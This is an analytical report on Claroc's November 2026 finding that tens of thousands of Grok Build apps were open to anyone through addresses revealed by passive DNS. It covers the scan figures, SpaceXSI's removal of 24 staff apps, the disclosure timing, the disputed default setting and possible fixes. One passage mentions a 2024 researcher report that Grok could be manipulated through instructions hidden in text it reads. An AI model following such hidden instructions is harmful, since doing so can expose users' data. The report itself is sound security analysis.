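# SpaceXSI's response to Claroc's November 2026 report on exposed Grok Build apps

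## Grok Build and what Claroc found

Grok Build is a feature of Grok, the AI chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI. A user describes an app in plain language, Grok writes it, and the user can publish it to the web from the same chat. On 10 November 2026 the security firm Claroc reported that 35,578 apps published this way required no sign-in, so anyone who had the address could open them. Most were games, calculators and the like. Some held hospital records, staff lists or passwords, and employees of SpaceXSI and the social network X had made 24 of them.

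SpaceXSI took those 24 apps offline. Accounts published up to 13 November do not report that it did the same for anyone else's apps. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Grok Build* that the company left the others up. Popular AI (2026), in *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*, says only that, as of 12 November, reporting had not established that the sharing defaults had changed across the platform or that the other exposed apps were secure.

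### The company and its two Grok Builds

Grok's maker was originally called xAI and became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. It was called SpaceXAI by July 2026 and SpaceXSI by November. Coverage uses different names for the same company. On 15 July, the software developer Simon Willison still wrote "xAI" while quoting a message in which Musk wrote "SpaceXAI". The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* uses "SpaceX's AI unit".

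SpaceXSI gave the name Grok Build to two products. The older one is a coding tool with a command-line interface (CLI), which means programmers use it by typing commands in a text window called the terminal. They start it in a folder of code on their own computer and have it work on the files there. According to Gergely's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, many developers tried it in July because it was the easiest way to use Grok 4.5, a newly released model.

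Some users noticed that Grok Build was uploading their files. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that a security researcher found the tool sending entire code repositories to a company-controlled storage bucket on Google's cloud, far more than it seemed to need for answering coding requests. Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026) quotes a user who had started the tool in their home directory and watched it upload login keys, a password manager's database, documents and photos. Musk promised to delete everything uploaded so far. The company disabled the uploading and released the tool's source code.

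The product covered in Claroc's report came out about two weeks later. On 28 July 2026 Benji Taylor announced an "app builder for Grok" in a post on X, which Popular AI reproduces. Users could make working apps and publish them immediately, each on its own domain, without leaving Grok. The first release was limited, but on 19 August the company opened the builder to every Grok plan. It requires no terminal or programming, so its users probably include many people who have never had to think about who can reach a web page they publish.

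Several headlines in November blurred the two products. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount*, called the app builder a "coding agent", as did the French site Developpez.com in *L'agent de codage Grok Build divulgue une multitude d'informations confidentielles*. Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, used "vibe-coding agent", after the slang for making software by describing it to an AI. These labels aren't exactly wrong, since the app builder does write code, but they fit the CLI at least as well, and a reader who remembered July could easily take the November story for more of the same.

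In July, the CLI uploaded files from programmers' computers to the company without the programmers asking it to. In November, the exposed material was in apps that people had chosen to publish, and the question was who else could load them. The company could delete the files uploaded in July, though Axios notes that developers might still have to replace any passwords and keys in them. An open app has to be removed or have its access setting changed.

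### How an unannounced address gets into a searchable record

Each published app gets its own name under grok.me, the domain on which SpaceXSI hosts these apps, as in my-app.grok.me. *Grok-Apps offen* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that about half the names Claroc saw consisted of four random words. A creator who sends the address to a few colleagues can reasonably feel that only those colleagues know it.

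Computers on the internet reach each other by numeric addresses, so a browser that has only the app's name must first look up its address through the Domain Name System, or DNS. The browser sends a query to a resolver, a server run by an internet provider, an employer or a public service. If the resolver has no recent copy of the answer, it gets one from the servers responsible for grok.me. It then passes the answer back to the browser, which uses the address to contact the app.

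Passive DNS is a record of such lookups. Operators place sensors where DNS traffic passes and store the names and answers they observe in databases that their customers can search. Security teams use these databases, for example, to trace the servers behind an attack. The practice long predates Grok. DomainTools, one such operator, describes a sensor network that has been recording for more than a decade. Sensors can't distinguish a company's public home page from an app meant for four people, so they log both names. A single visit can be enough, even if it is only the creator checking that the app works.

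Four random words make an app's name hard to guess. If the words came from a list of 2,000, there would be 2,000⁴, or 16 trillion, possible combinations. If half of the roughly 37,600 live apps that Claroc found had such names, a stranger trying combinations at random would need about 850 million tries for each app they hit. Passive DNS removes the need to guess because its records already contain the complete name. Adding more words would make names harder to guess but wouldn't keep them out of those records.

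The weakness comes from putting the random words in the hostname, the part of the address before the first single slash. DNS lookups include the hostname but, as Popular AI points out, not the path that follows it. Lookups would not reveal random words placed in the path, though a recipient could still forward the link or a search engine could index it.

A hard-to-guess address is therefore not an access control, wherever the random part goes. An access control checks each visitor, can turn away someone who has the full address, and lets the owner withdraw one person's permission without affecting anyone else's. An address works the same way for everyone who has it, and the creator can't take it back from one of them. If a newspaper printed the addresses of both kinds of app, any reader could open the apps shared with anyone who has the link, but not those restricted to their creators. Claroc's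 scan was close to such a test, and nearly 2,000 of the apps whose addresses it found still blocked access.

### The scan

Claroc collected subdomains of grok.me, requested each address and recorded the response. Developpez.com describes this as passive enumeration, not a break-in. The open apps had no access controls on entry, so Claroc did not have to bypass any. The percentages below are calculated from counts given by Popular AI.

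| | Number | Share of addresses tried | Share of live apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names found | 43,601 | | |
| Addresses tried | 43,551 | 100% | |
| Apps still online | 37,571 | 86.3% | 100% |
| Opened without sign-in | 35,578 | 81.7% | 94.7% |
| Required sign-in | 1,993 | 4.6% | 5.3% |

The apps in the last row returned HTTP 401, the standard web server code meaning that a visitor must authenticate first. The last two rows add up to the number of live apps, so each live app is in one of those two groups.

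Of the 37,571 apps that were online when Claroc tried them, 35,578 were open, which gives the widely repeated figure of 94.7%. 凤凰网's *马斯克自家AI暴露自家机密？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, wrongly presents this figure in its summary line as a share of the 43,551 addresses tried. The correct share of those addresses is 81.7%, because 5,980 of them no longer led to a live app.

The 94.7% figure covers only published apps whose names reached the records, not everything people have made with the builder. The total number of Grok projects is unknown. The records probably overrepresent open apps, because an app shared around an office or a group chat gets looked up from many places, which gives sensors more chances to record its name, while an app that only its creator can open may be looked up from just one or two. This would raise the percentage by an unknown amount, though the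 effect would have to be enormous for open apps to be a minority. It does not affect the count of at least 35,578 open apps.

Most of the apps Claroc found were games, landing pages (single pages that advertise something) and similar projects, which people publish for strangers to load. The high share of open apps is also not a failure rate, because it counts creators who chose openness together with any who overlooked the choice. Some may have overlooked it, since the publish panel in Claroc's own paid account had "Anyone with the link" already selected.

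"Open" here means only that the app loaded for a visitor who had not signed in. Claroc did not test whether such a visitor could also change or delete records in other people's apps. The researchers say they did not sign in to those apps, alter their data or use any password they came across. They tested changes only on two apps of their own, with made-up data, and both had faulty access checks. This shows that such faults occur, but not how common they are among the 35,578.

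### What the open apps contained

Claroc used automated screening and manual review to assess what the open apps exposed. It estimated that about one in ten, or some 3,600 apps, contained sensitive or internal information, and that roughly 650 to 800 held private data. It rated the material in about 2% of the open apps, or around 700, as high or critical in severity.

The last two figures are close in size, but they measure different things and may not cover the same apps. Exposing a confidential sales plan can be severe even if the plan contains little about any private person. The gap between one in ten and 2% matters more for judging the scale of the problem. If both estimates are right, about four-fifths of the apps with sensitive or internal content fell below Claroc's two top grades.

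These numbers are less certain than the scan count, which anyone sending the same requests at the same time should have been able to roughly reproduce. Cornelißen reports that the range of 650 to 800 was extrapolated from a sample, so it depends on how representative that sample is. It also depends on what the reviewers considered private, and the severity grades depend on Claroc's judgement too. Claroc has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells security services for AI-built apps, and its report, which Cornelißen lists as "GhostShares 2", advertises them at the end. Cornelißen adds that Claroc explains its method openly. The press accounts all take these figures from Claroc, so their agreement does not independently confirm them.

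The individual finds are easier to assess than the totals. One app held a clinical briefing from an intensive care unit, including a patient's laboratory values. Another held a staff roster for a hospital group with more than 3,500 employees. Claroc also found a fire service's shift schedule and the names and email addresses of job applicants. These are ordinary working documents that an employee might well want to turn into an app.

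A timesheet app included the passwords for its 18 user accounts, in plain text, in the code it sent to each visitor's browser. Anyone can view that code with tools built into the browser, so visitors could read the passwords without logging in. Restricting access to the app would stop new visitors from seeing them, but it wouldn't protect passwords that someone had already copied. The passwords would therefore also need to be changed, both in the app and on any other account where an employee had reused one.

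Besides SpaceXSI and X, Claroc identified 30 organisations whose internal material appeared in open apps, but it has not published their names. Six are in the Fortune 500, the list of the largest American companies by revenue. Januschewsky reports that 26 of the 30 have more than 1,000 employees.

Thirty organisations is a small number next to 650 to 800 apps with private data, probably because the count includes only those that Claroc could recognise. A large company's app may contain a logo, product name or internal system address that identifies the company, while a dentist's appointment list or a club's membership roll may not. If so, the prominence of large employers among the 30 is weak evidence of who was most exposed, and the true number of affected organisations is probably higher. The count would also exclude private individuals' apps.

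It is unknown whether anyone exploited the open apps before Claroc looked. Claroc found that strangers could load the material, but there is no public evidence that anyone else collected it. Others could have found the apps, because passive DNS databases have other users and the builder had been out for fifteen weeks when the report appeared. If SpaceXSI kept server logs, they might settle the question for particular apps by showing which visitors loaded them and when.

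## How SpaceXSI received the report and which apps it removed

Claroc first wrote to SpaceXSI about the exposed apps on Sunday, 8 November 2026. It wrote again on Monday and published its findings on Tuesday. By Wednesday, SpaceXSI had taken down all 24 staff-built apps and, according to Claroc, no others.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 8 November | Claroc contacts SpaceXSI | Claroc's word |
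| Monday 9 November | Claroc reports 22 more staff-built apps | Claroc's word |
| Day not reported | Claroc tags Elon Musk and Matt Palmer on X | Posts on a public network |
| Tuesday 10 November | Claroc publishes | The report itself |
| By Wednesday 11 November | SpaceXSI removes the 24 apps | Claroc's word |

Popular AI describes the 22 apps as additional, so the first message presumably covered the other two. According to Cornelißen, Claroc used the address in SpaceXSI's security.txt, a file that companies keep in a standard place on their websites to tell researchers where to send such reports. Claroc had received no reply when it published, although SpaceXSI gave a statement to a journalist. Januschewsky adds that someone in charge at Claroc tagged Musk and Palmer, a manager for Grok, on X after no answer came.

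Claroc is the only source for the two messages and the lack of a reply. SpaceXSI could check both claims against its own mailbox, but no account up to 13 November reports that it has confirmed or disputed them. The claim that the apps were removed also comes from the researchers, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026).

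SpaceXSI did not acknowledge Claroc's messages, but the first arrived on a Sunday, which left the company about one working day before publication. Somebody there may well have read them, since all 24 apps went down and a post on X or a reporter's question is unlikely to contain two dozen addresses. The company could also have found the apps by searching its own employees' accounts. Still, a one-line reply would have taken a minute, and without one Claroc could not tell whether anyone was working on the problem.

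It isn't clear whether the private messages or the public pressure got the apps removed. 凤凰网 places the removal after the reports of 8 and 9 November, while Januschewsky places it after the posts on X and the company's statement to journalists, and both can be right. If SpaceXSI removed the apps before Tuesday, it acted on a private report within two days, which would be quick. It would look much less responsive if it removed them on Tuesday night, when the story was already in the press.

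### What the staff had published

One of the apps was an onboarding plan for a new hire in the enterprise sales team. It was marked confidential and included the addresses of internal systems. An outsider can't normally get into a system with just its address, but an attacker can use the addresses to learn which systems exist and to make a fake email from the IT department more convincing.

Another app was a map of sales territories covering 594 customer accounts. Januschewsky describes these as strategic accounts and says the map included deals that the sales team was still trying to close. A competitor could have used it as a call list. Staff had also published eight advertising proposals from X, one of which was for a US federal agency and marked confidential. If each proposal was a separate app, these items account for ten of the 24. Popular AI lists campaign reports among the others.

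This is all sales and advertising material, and exposing it would mainly hurt SpaceXSI, X and the businesses they deal with. The hospital and job-applicant records in other people's apps, by contrast, were about private individuals who had no part in publishing them.

*马斯克Grok泄露自家机密！SpaceX特斯拉工资绩效全曝光，患者隐私也没逃过* (henry, 2026) describes another app, a scorecard from a Tesla service centre with the names, efficiency and bonuses of 22 technicians. SpaceXSI probably did not remove the scorecard, because Tesla is a separate company and Claroc attributes the 24 apps to staff of SpaceXSI and X.

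The 24 apps are about 0.7% of the roughly 3,560 that Claroc thought held sensitive or internal material. They are about 0.07% of the 35,578 apps that Claroc found open, but that percentage understates the response because most of those were games and similar apps that nobody needed to close. Even if all 24 staff-built apps were among the 700 or so that Claroc rated high or critical, SpaceXSI would have dealt with only about 3.4% of that group.

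### What happened to everyone else's apps

SpaceXSI left other users' apps up, according to The Hacker News (11 November), Cornelißen (12 November) and Januschewsky (13 November). The Hacker News and Januschewsky both cite Claroc. 凤凰网 wrote more cautiously on 12 November that nobody had announced what would happen to these apps, and Popular AI's position is similar.

IBTimes UK's 11 November headline, *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026), continues "Then Its Apps Went Offline", but doesn't specify how many apps closed or who closed them. Readers would naturally assume it means the apps with the medical and navy data. It may instead refer to the 24 staff-built apps, or to apps whose owners closed them after hearing from Claroc, which began writing to affected organisations on 10 November. Either way, SpaceXSI would not have closed other users' apps.

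About 14% of the addresses Claroc tried were already dead, although the builder was at most fifteen weeks old. An app that has gone offline since the report is therefore weak evidence that SpaceXSI acted. A second scan showing that thousands of apps had suddenly gone offline, or an announcement from the company, would be better evidence, but the accounts up to 13 November contain neither.

By that date, SpaceXSI had therefore most likely removed the staff-built apps and left the rest to their creators. This conclusion relies on Claroc's claim, and Claroc has an interest in the story, but SpaceXSI had an obvious reason to correct the claim if it was false, and there is no report that it did.

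SpaceXSI removed exactly the apps that Claroc is known to have reported to it individually. How harshly to judge SpaceXSI depends partly on whether Claroc also sent it the addresses of the intensive care briefing and the timesheet with 18 passwords, which isn't publicly known. If Claroc did, it is hard to excuse leaving those apps online. If it didn't, SpaceXSI would have had to find them among some 35,000 others, most of them harmless, and removing them all would have annoyed the creators of public games.

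SpaceXSI could still have found them, since it hosts the apps and knows whose accounts they belong to. Claroc had sorted the apps from the outside, and SpaceXSI could have asked it for a list. SpaceXSI could also have moved doubtful apps to "Only you" instead of deleting them. That would have shut out strangers and left each app intact for its creator, who could have reopened it if the restriction was a mistake. Removing employees' apps was simpler because the company could settle the matter internally, but that hardly justifies leaving a patient's laboratory values open to anyone.

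### Whether two days was enough notice

Security researchers usually tell a product's maker about a flaw privately and allow time for a fix before they publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such reports, has long had a policy of publishing 45 days after it first contacts the maker, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a policy in 2021 that gives makers 90 days. If the fix comes in time, the team normally holds back the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install it. The deadline is seven days instead of 90 for flaws that attackers are already using.

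Claroc's two days were much shorter than any of these periods. But 45 and 90 days make most sense for software that the maker has to fix and customers then have to update. SpaceXSI runs Grok Build on its own servers, so it could have restricted every published app centrally, probably within hours. CERT/CC's policy also allows earlier publication in unusual circumstances, such as active attacks. The seven-day deadline is a closer comparison, but it applies to flaws under attack, and nobody has shown that anyone exploited the open apps before Claroc found them.

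Claroc had good reasons to hurry. The data was already open, so each day of waiting gave strangers another day to load it. The method of finding it was also public. In October a researcher had shown that passive DNS revealed the addresses of pages shared through Muse, another AI product, and anyone who had read about this could try the same search on grok.me. Creators could also see the default setting whenever they published an app, so Claroc could not have kept it secret by staying silent.

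The company had received private security reports before. In December 2024 Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quoted a researcher who had told the company about ways to manipulate Grok's answers and extract users' data by hiding instructions in text that it reads. The researcher answered the company's questions for several weeks. The company then closed all the reports as "Informational", a label for findings that a company doesn't plan to treat as flaws, and the researcher published the findings.

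In 2025, a leaked key gave access to at least 60 of the company's private or specially trained AI models. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that GitGuardian, a firm that looks for leaked passwords and keys, alerted an employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted the company's security team. The team told GitGuardian to submit the finding through HackerOne, a website where companies receive security reports and pay rewards for them.

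These cases make Claroc's impatience easier to understand, but they don't show that waiting would have been useless. GitGuardian's first alert went to one employee, not to the people whose job was to deal with it. In the 2024 case, the company engaged with the researcher, though the researcher thought its conclusion was wrong. Claroc used an official channel but allowed too little time to tell whether SpaceXSI was ignoring the report or hadn't got to it yet. Later events support Claroc more strongly, because if SpaceXSI left the other apps open for three days while journalists were writing about them, a month without publicity probably wouldn't have persuaded it to close them.

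The argument for waiting is that publishing helps other people find the exposed apps. Claroc withheld the names of the 30 organisations, but it published the domain, the method and a description of the kinds of records available. At ten requests a second, a copycat could try all 43,551 addresses in about 73 minutes. Sorting through the results would take longer, but anyone hunting for passwords could automate much of that. Someone could have done all this before 10 November, but far more people knew afterwards that it was worth doing.

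Claroc also published a flaw that SpaceXSI couldn't fix by changing who can open an app. One of Claroc's two test apps was a customer list for a sales team of four. Grok had written code that added everyone who signed in as a team member before checking whether they were one, so everyone passed. An outsider with a Google account could read the customer list, edit one record and delete another. The usual reasons for giving notice apply almost in full to this flaw, because if Grok made the same mistake in other people's apps, their creators would have to repair code that was already running, and an attacker who read the report would know to try signing in.

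Early publication reduces harm only if it shortens the exposure enough. Suppose, for illustration, that publicity makes a stranger ten times as likely to open an app on any given day. An app that would otherwise have stayed exposed for 100 days is then safer with publication only if its exposure ends within ten. The staff-built apps easily met that condition. The others might meet it if their creators read the news or heard from Claroc, but many people who made an app for a small office or club won't have done either.

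Claroc sells security services, so it also had a commercial reason to publish soon. Once the Muse case had made the method public, another firm could have scanned grok.me and published first if Claroc had waited 45 days. The argument for publishing quickly doesn't depend on Claroc's motives, but they are a reason to ask whether it could have waited a little longer.

Claroc probably could have given more notice, at least to the organisations whose data was exposed. It began writing to them on the day it published, so they had even less notice than SpaceXSI. Those it had identified could have closed their own apps and changed any exposed passwords without waiting for SpaceXSI. Some of the apps might already have been open for as long as fifteen weeks, so delaying publication by a few more days would have added little to the risk while giving a hospital time to act before strangers knew where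 to look.

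## The disputed default access setting

In a statement to journalists about Claroc's findings, SpaceXSI said that Grok apps are private until their creator shares them, that publishing takes several steps, and that employee accounts start with "Only you" selected. Claroc had found "Anyone with the link" already selected in the publish panel of its own paid account. These claims can all be true, though some coverage presents them as contradictory.

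A creator decides whether to publish an app and who can open it once it is published. No stranger can load the app until the creator clicks Publish. According to The Hacker News, the access panel in Claroc's account offered "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you". SpaceXSI's first two points are about the decision to publish, while Claroc's finding is about who can open the app. A creator who completes every step without changing the panel's setting ends up with an open app.

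Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026) reports that SpaceXSI disputed that apps were published automatically. Claroc accepts that publishing is the user's decision, so this part of the statement doesn't answer its complaint. Claroc replied that the extra clicks protect nothing if the open setting is already selected when the user reaches it. This is slightly overstated, because the steps protect people who never meant to publish, though they don't help someone who wants to share an app with six colleagues and doesn't notice that the setting gives everyone else access too.

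The accounts paraphrase the statement, and they differ on when apps stop being private. Januschewsky and 凤凰网 say apps stay private until the creator shares them, while Popular AI, which links to a report by the technology site The Next Web, says they stay private until the creator chooses to publish. If SpaceXSI meant publishing, the claim is true and Claroc agrees with it. But if it meant sending someone the link, the claim is wrong for apps on the open setting, because a stranger may find them through passive DNS before the creator sends the link to anyone.

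Claroc's evidence about the default comes from two test apps it published from one paid account. Free accounts or other plans may have had a different default, since companies often show different versions of a screen to different users. However, SpaceXSI's statement indirectly supports Claroc. The company reportedly claimed a private default only for its employees. If ordinary customers had the same default, the obvious rebuttal would have been to say so.

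### The August announcement

SpaceXAI had already published a picture of the panel in *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026), the 19 August announcement that opened the builder to every plan. The picture shows an app called Tiny City that is ready to publish. The app's status is "Not published", its address is tiny-city.grok.me, and its access field reads "Anyone with the link".

The company captioned the picture as an illustration, so the picture can't prove what real users saw. A designer may have drawn it from scratch, or picked the access setting that suited an app meant for a wide audience. In the version Claroc tested, Grok suggested four random words for an app's name, but the address in the picture has two. Someone may therefore have edited the panel before taking the picture, and they could have changed the access setting too.

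The picture shows that, twelve weeks before Claroc's report, the company regarded "Anyone with the link" as an ordinary setting to present to new users. Claroc's test is better evidence of the default because the researchers used the live product, but the picture makes it less likely that they saw only a brief experiment or an oddity of their own account.

The announcement's text may have misled readers more than the picture did. It said creators could open an app to "just you, anyone with the link, or the whole internet". A reader would reasonably conclude that the link option kept out people who hadn't been given the link. That option may have kept an app out of search engines or public listings, but it didn't stop anyone who found the address in passive DNS from opening it.

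This list also differs from the one Claroc saw in November, which included "Invited users" and had no separate setting for the whole internet. SpaceXSI may have revised the panel in between, or the announcement may have described it imprecisely. If the panel changed, the default could have changed too, so the November test can't establish what every creator saw in August.

### How 24 staff-built apps could be open

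If employee accounts start on "Only you", someone or something must have widened access to the staff-built apps that SpaceXSI later took down. Januschewsky suggests that either employees deliberately made their sales pipeline public or the default wasn't what the company claimed. At least three explanations are consistent with the company's claim, but all are inferences, and SpaceXSI has not publicly confirmed any of them.

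Employees may have changed the setting on purpose, because "Only you" would have shut out the people that most of the apps Claroc described were made for. These apps included an onboarding plan for a new hire, a territory map for a sales team, and an advertising proposal for a client. Choosing "Anyone with the link" is quicker than listing everyone who should have access, and it may have been the only practical way to share an app with a client who had no Grok account. An employee who chose it may have wanted to share the app with only a few people and assumed that nobody else would find the link.

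Some employees may instead have used personal accounts. The builder works on phones, and people often do a bit of work from their own accounts. SpaceXSI probably recognises employees by their work email addresses or company accounts, so it would have given personal accounts the same default as customers' accounts. X staff could also fall outside the company's claim if it covered only SpaceXSI accounts, and at least the eight advertising proposals came from X.

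SpaceXSI may also have introduced the private default after staff had published some of the apps, or even after Claroc's first message on 8 November. The accounts describe the default in the present tense and give no start date. A new default normally applies only to apps published afterwards, so the older ones would have stayed open.

Someone most likely changed the setting on the proposals deliberately, since staff made them for people outside the company. There is less evidence about the other apps. SpaceXSI could probably settle the question from its own records, which should show when each app was published, from which account, and perhaps whether anyone changed the setting.

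Knowing how many staff-built apps stayed closed would also help. If staff had published 500 apps, the 24 open ones would be about 5% of the total, and the private default would look fairly effective. If they had published only 30, 80% would have been open. Claroc couldn't count the closed apps from outside, because a closed app only returns a refusal.

### The comparison with ChatGPT

OpenAI's ChatGPT also has an app builder that puts each app on its own subdomain, so its app names can get into passive DNS records in the same way. When Claroc shared an app there, however, the access setting was "Only me" until the researchers changed it, The Hacker News reports. A stranger who found the address of an app with that setting could not open it.

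Grok Build and ChatGPT apps use similar addresses but had different default access settings in Claroc's tests, which suggests that SpaceXSI could have kept its address system and still protected creators who overlooked the setting. The tests don't show how many ChatGPT apps are open in practice, because they covered only the default, and a ChatGPT user who switches to link access takes much the same risk as a Grok user. Comparing the results of the two defaults would require a scan of ChatGPT's apps.

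Januschewsky compares Grok's default to a hotel that gives every guest a room number and leaves the doors unlocked. Guests can lock their doors, but only if they know they have to. The comparison fits the hospital roster and the timesheet better than the games, whose creators wanted strangers to use them. A good default has to work for both kinds of app, or at least make the more harmful mistake harder to make.

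### Whether SpaceXSI changed the default

As of 12 November, no change had been confirmed for ordinary users. Radar Digital reported no confirmation of a general change to Grok's publishing settings, and Popular AI found the same for sharing defaults. No change to the form of the links was reported either.

SpaceXSI hasn't announced a change to the default, but it could have made one on its servers anyway, perhaps for only some accounts at first. The simplest check is to publish an empty app from a new account and see which setting is already selected. An older account is less reliable because the panel might show the owner's last choice instead of the default. A change to the links would be easier to spot, since new addresses would have a random string after the hostname.

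Even a confirmed change to the default would not necessarily have restricted access to the apps Claroc found, because SpaceXSI would also have had to apply it to apps already published.

### What each fix would protect and break

Four changes could reduce the exposure, but they help different people. The most urgent change for existing apps that hold private data is to close them, because this can protect the data before the apps' creators hear about the problem. For new apps, a private default would probably help most.

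| Fix | Apps already open | New apps whose creator overlooks the setting | New apps whose creator chooses link sharing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private default | No protection | Closed to strangers | No protection | Creators who want an audience must change the setting |
| Closing existing apps until creators confirm | Closed to strangers | No protection | No protection | Working links fail until creators respond |
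| Secret in the path | Protected from DNS searches if the old addresses stop working | Protected from DNS searches | Protected from DNS searches | Longer links, and creators must resend old ones |
| Warning before publishing | No protection | Helps those who read it | Helps those who read it | An extra interruption |

Claroc estimated that about 32,000 of the open apps held nothing sensitive or internal. If their creators had each needed five seconds to change the setting from a private default, they would have spent about 44 hours in total since the builder came out. Keeping closed even a few of the 650 to 800 apps that held private data would have been well worth that time.

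People are also more likely to notice when an app is wrongly set to private than when it is wrongly set to public. If a creator leaves a game on "Only you" by mistake, the first friend who tries the link will complain, and the creator can fix it in a minute. If they leave a patient list on "Anyone with the link", the link works for everyone they send it to, so they have no reason to check the setting again. A private default makes the first mistake more common but the second rarer. This is the best argument for a private default, apart from the EU's legal rule on the subject.

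SpaceXSI has a commercial reason to prefer the open setting. It promoted the apps for posting on X, where each link appears as a banner and games get a play control. A game that people couldn't open from a post would be a poor advertisement for Grok. The company could avoid that by preselecting nothing and making each creator choose. This would take about as long as changing a default, and nobody could leave an app open just by clicking through.

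SpaceXSI could also choose the default according to what the app does. The August announcement advertised Connectors, a feature that brings business data into apps such as dashboards, so the company knew people would use the builder for more than games. An app that uses Connectors or stores customer records could start on "Only you", and a game on "Anyone with the link". Grok writes the code, so it could often distinguish between these apps, though it would misclassify some. If SpaceXSI's statement about employee accounts is accurate, the company can already vary the default by user, and varying it by app shouldn't be much harder.

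A restricted setting might also have limited the exposure caused by the faulty sign-in in Claroc's sales-team app. The code Grok wrote let in anyone with a Google account, but with "Invited users" selected, SpaceXSI's servers should block uninvited visitors before that code runs. This works only if the restriction covers the app's database as well as its pages. Claroc published both test apps with link access, so its tests don't show whether the database is covered.

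A private default would do little to protect apps whose owners have a reason to change it, and the staff-built apps may be an example. If SpaceXSI's own employees switched confidential documents from "Only you" to link access, customers will too. Making "Invited users" quick to set up and usable by people without a Grok account might prevent more of these cases than a private default would.

SpaceXSI could switch apps that are already open to "Only you" and ask their creators whether to reopen them. The maker of Muse went further in October, when it disabled sharing altogether in response to a similar problem. Switching every open app would also block access to the harmless ones. Some creators have forgotten about their apps and would never answer, so strangers could permanently lose a calculator they still use. If a business had pointed its own domain at a Grok-built page, its customers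 would no longer be able to open it.

Screening the apps first would avoid most of this damage. Suppose an automated check caught 90% of the sensitive apps and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. SpaceXSI would then close about 4,800 apps (3,200 sensitive and 1,600 harmless) instead of all 35,578. The check would miss about 360 sensitive apps, so SpaceXSI would still need to write to the creators of the apps left open. These error rates are made up, but even a mediocre check would be far less disruptive than closing every app.

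Putting a secret in the path of each app's address would counter the method Claroc used to find the apps. An address might be my-app.grok.me/ followed by 22 random letters and digits, and the server would refuse any visitor who knew only the hostname from DNS records. Of the four fixes, only this one would help creators who want link sharing without managing a guest list. It would also make "Anyone with the link" a much more accurate description of who can get in.

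SpaceXSI should keep each app on its own subdomain and add the secret to that hostname, rather than move all the apps to one shared hostname. Browsers use the hostname to keep sites apart, so code on one site can't read what another has stored in a visitor's browser. If all the apps shared a hostname, a malicious game could read data that a timesheet app had saved in the same browser.

The names of existing apps are already in passive DNS records, so adding a secret would protect them only if the old addresses stopped working. Every creator would then have to send a new link, which is more work than confirming a setting. If the secret leaked, the creator could replace it, but this would lock out everyone with the old link, including intended users.

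A warning would be the easiest of the four to add and probably the weakest. People get used to dismissing warnings, especially if the same one appears for every game and calculator. SpaceXSI could show the warning only when an app appears to contain names, health information or passwords, and list the data it found. A creator who reads that an app contains 18 passwords is more likely to stop than one who reads a general reminder about privacy.

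SpaceXSI could also change the label on the setting. "Anyone with the link" sounds as if the creator controls who has the link, but with these addresses they don't. "Anyone on the internet, without signing in" would be accurate and would take no extra clicks. It might put off a few people who only wanted to show friends a game, but they could still choose it, and someone about to publish a staff roster would understand much better what they were agreeing to.

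## Notifying affected people and answering to regulators

No account published by 13 November reports that SpaceXSI warned anyone whose data was in an open app. The company's only known responses were to take the 24 staff-built apps offline and give journalists a statement. Januschewsky, citing the technology news site The Decoder, writes that the company had not committed to contacting the affected creators and that Claroc was contacting them instead.

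The law may not have required SpaceXSI to do much more. Breach laws mostly put the main duties on the organisation that decides how to use the data, and for a hospital roster that is normally the hospital. But a hospital can't report an exposed app it doesn't know about, and only SpaceXSI could contact every creator.

### Who can reach whom

An open app can affect its creator, the organisation the creator works for and the people whose data it holds. The creator has to close the app and change any exposed passwords. The organisation has to find out what strangers could see and whether it must report the exposure. The people whose data the app holds may want to watch for scam calls, or may just want to know that their data was exposed.

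SpaceXSI hosts the apps and has their creators' account details, so it could have automatically emailed every creator of an open app to say that anyone on the internet could load it and to explain how to change that. It wouldn't have needed to judge which apps were sensitive, since the creator of a game could ignore the email.

Claroc could recognise some employers from their apps' content, but this would rarely give it the email address of the employee who made the app. The creators Januschewsky says Claroc is contacting are probably mostly the organisations it could recognise.

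| Who needs to know | Who can contact them | Notices known up to 13 November |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | SpaceXSI, through their accounts | None from SpaceXSI, possibly some from Claroc |
| Organisations | Claroc, if the app identifies them; SpaceXSI, if the creator used a work account | Claroc began writing on 10 November |
| People whose data an app held | Usually the creator or the organisation | None |

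An email to the creator might not be enough, because someone who put a staff list online without permission has a reason to close the app quietly and tell no one at work. SpaceXSI can sometimes reach the employer without the creator's help. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) allow it to link an account opened with a work email address to the employer's Grok Enterprise subscription, whose administrator can then monitor and control the account. If the creator used a personal address, SpaceXSI would have to work out the employer from the app's content, as Claroc did.

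SpaceXSI could identify the customers affected by the staff-built apps, because it and X know who is on the sales map and who was to receive the advertising proposals. It isn't publicly known whether either company told them. Some of those customers may have contracts that require notice when confidential material gets out, and a federal agency would probably want to know even without such a requirement.

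### How the terms divide responsibility

SpaceXSI's consumer terms, last updated on 27 October, two weeks before Claroc's report, leave users with nearly all the responsibility. Users are responsible for "User Content", which includes both what they give Grok and what Grok produces from it. If Grok writes a faulty access check, as it did in Claroc's sales-team test, the creator is therefore responsible under the terms. Users also have to ensure that "appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place", which is a lot to ask of people who chose the builder because it needs no programming.

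The security clause is similarly one-sided. Users provide their data at their own risk and must tell SpaceXSI immediately about any breach of security or unauthorised use of their account, but these terms don't require SpaceXSI to tell them about a breach. SpaceXSI also caps its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user has paid, except for wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

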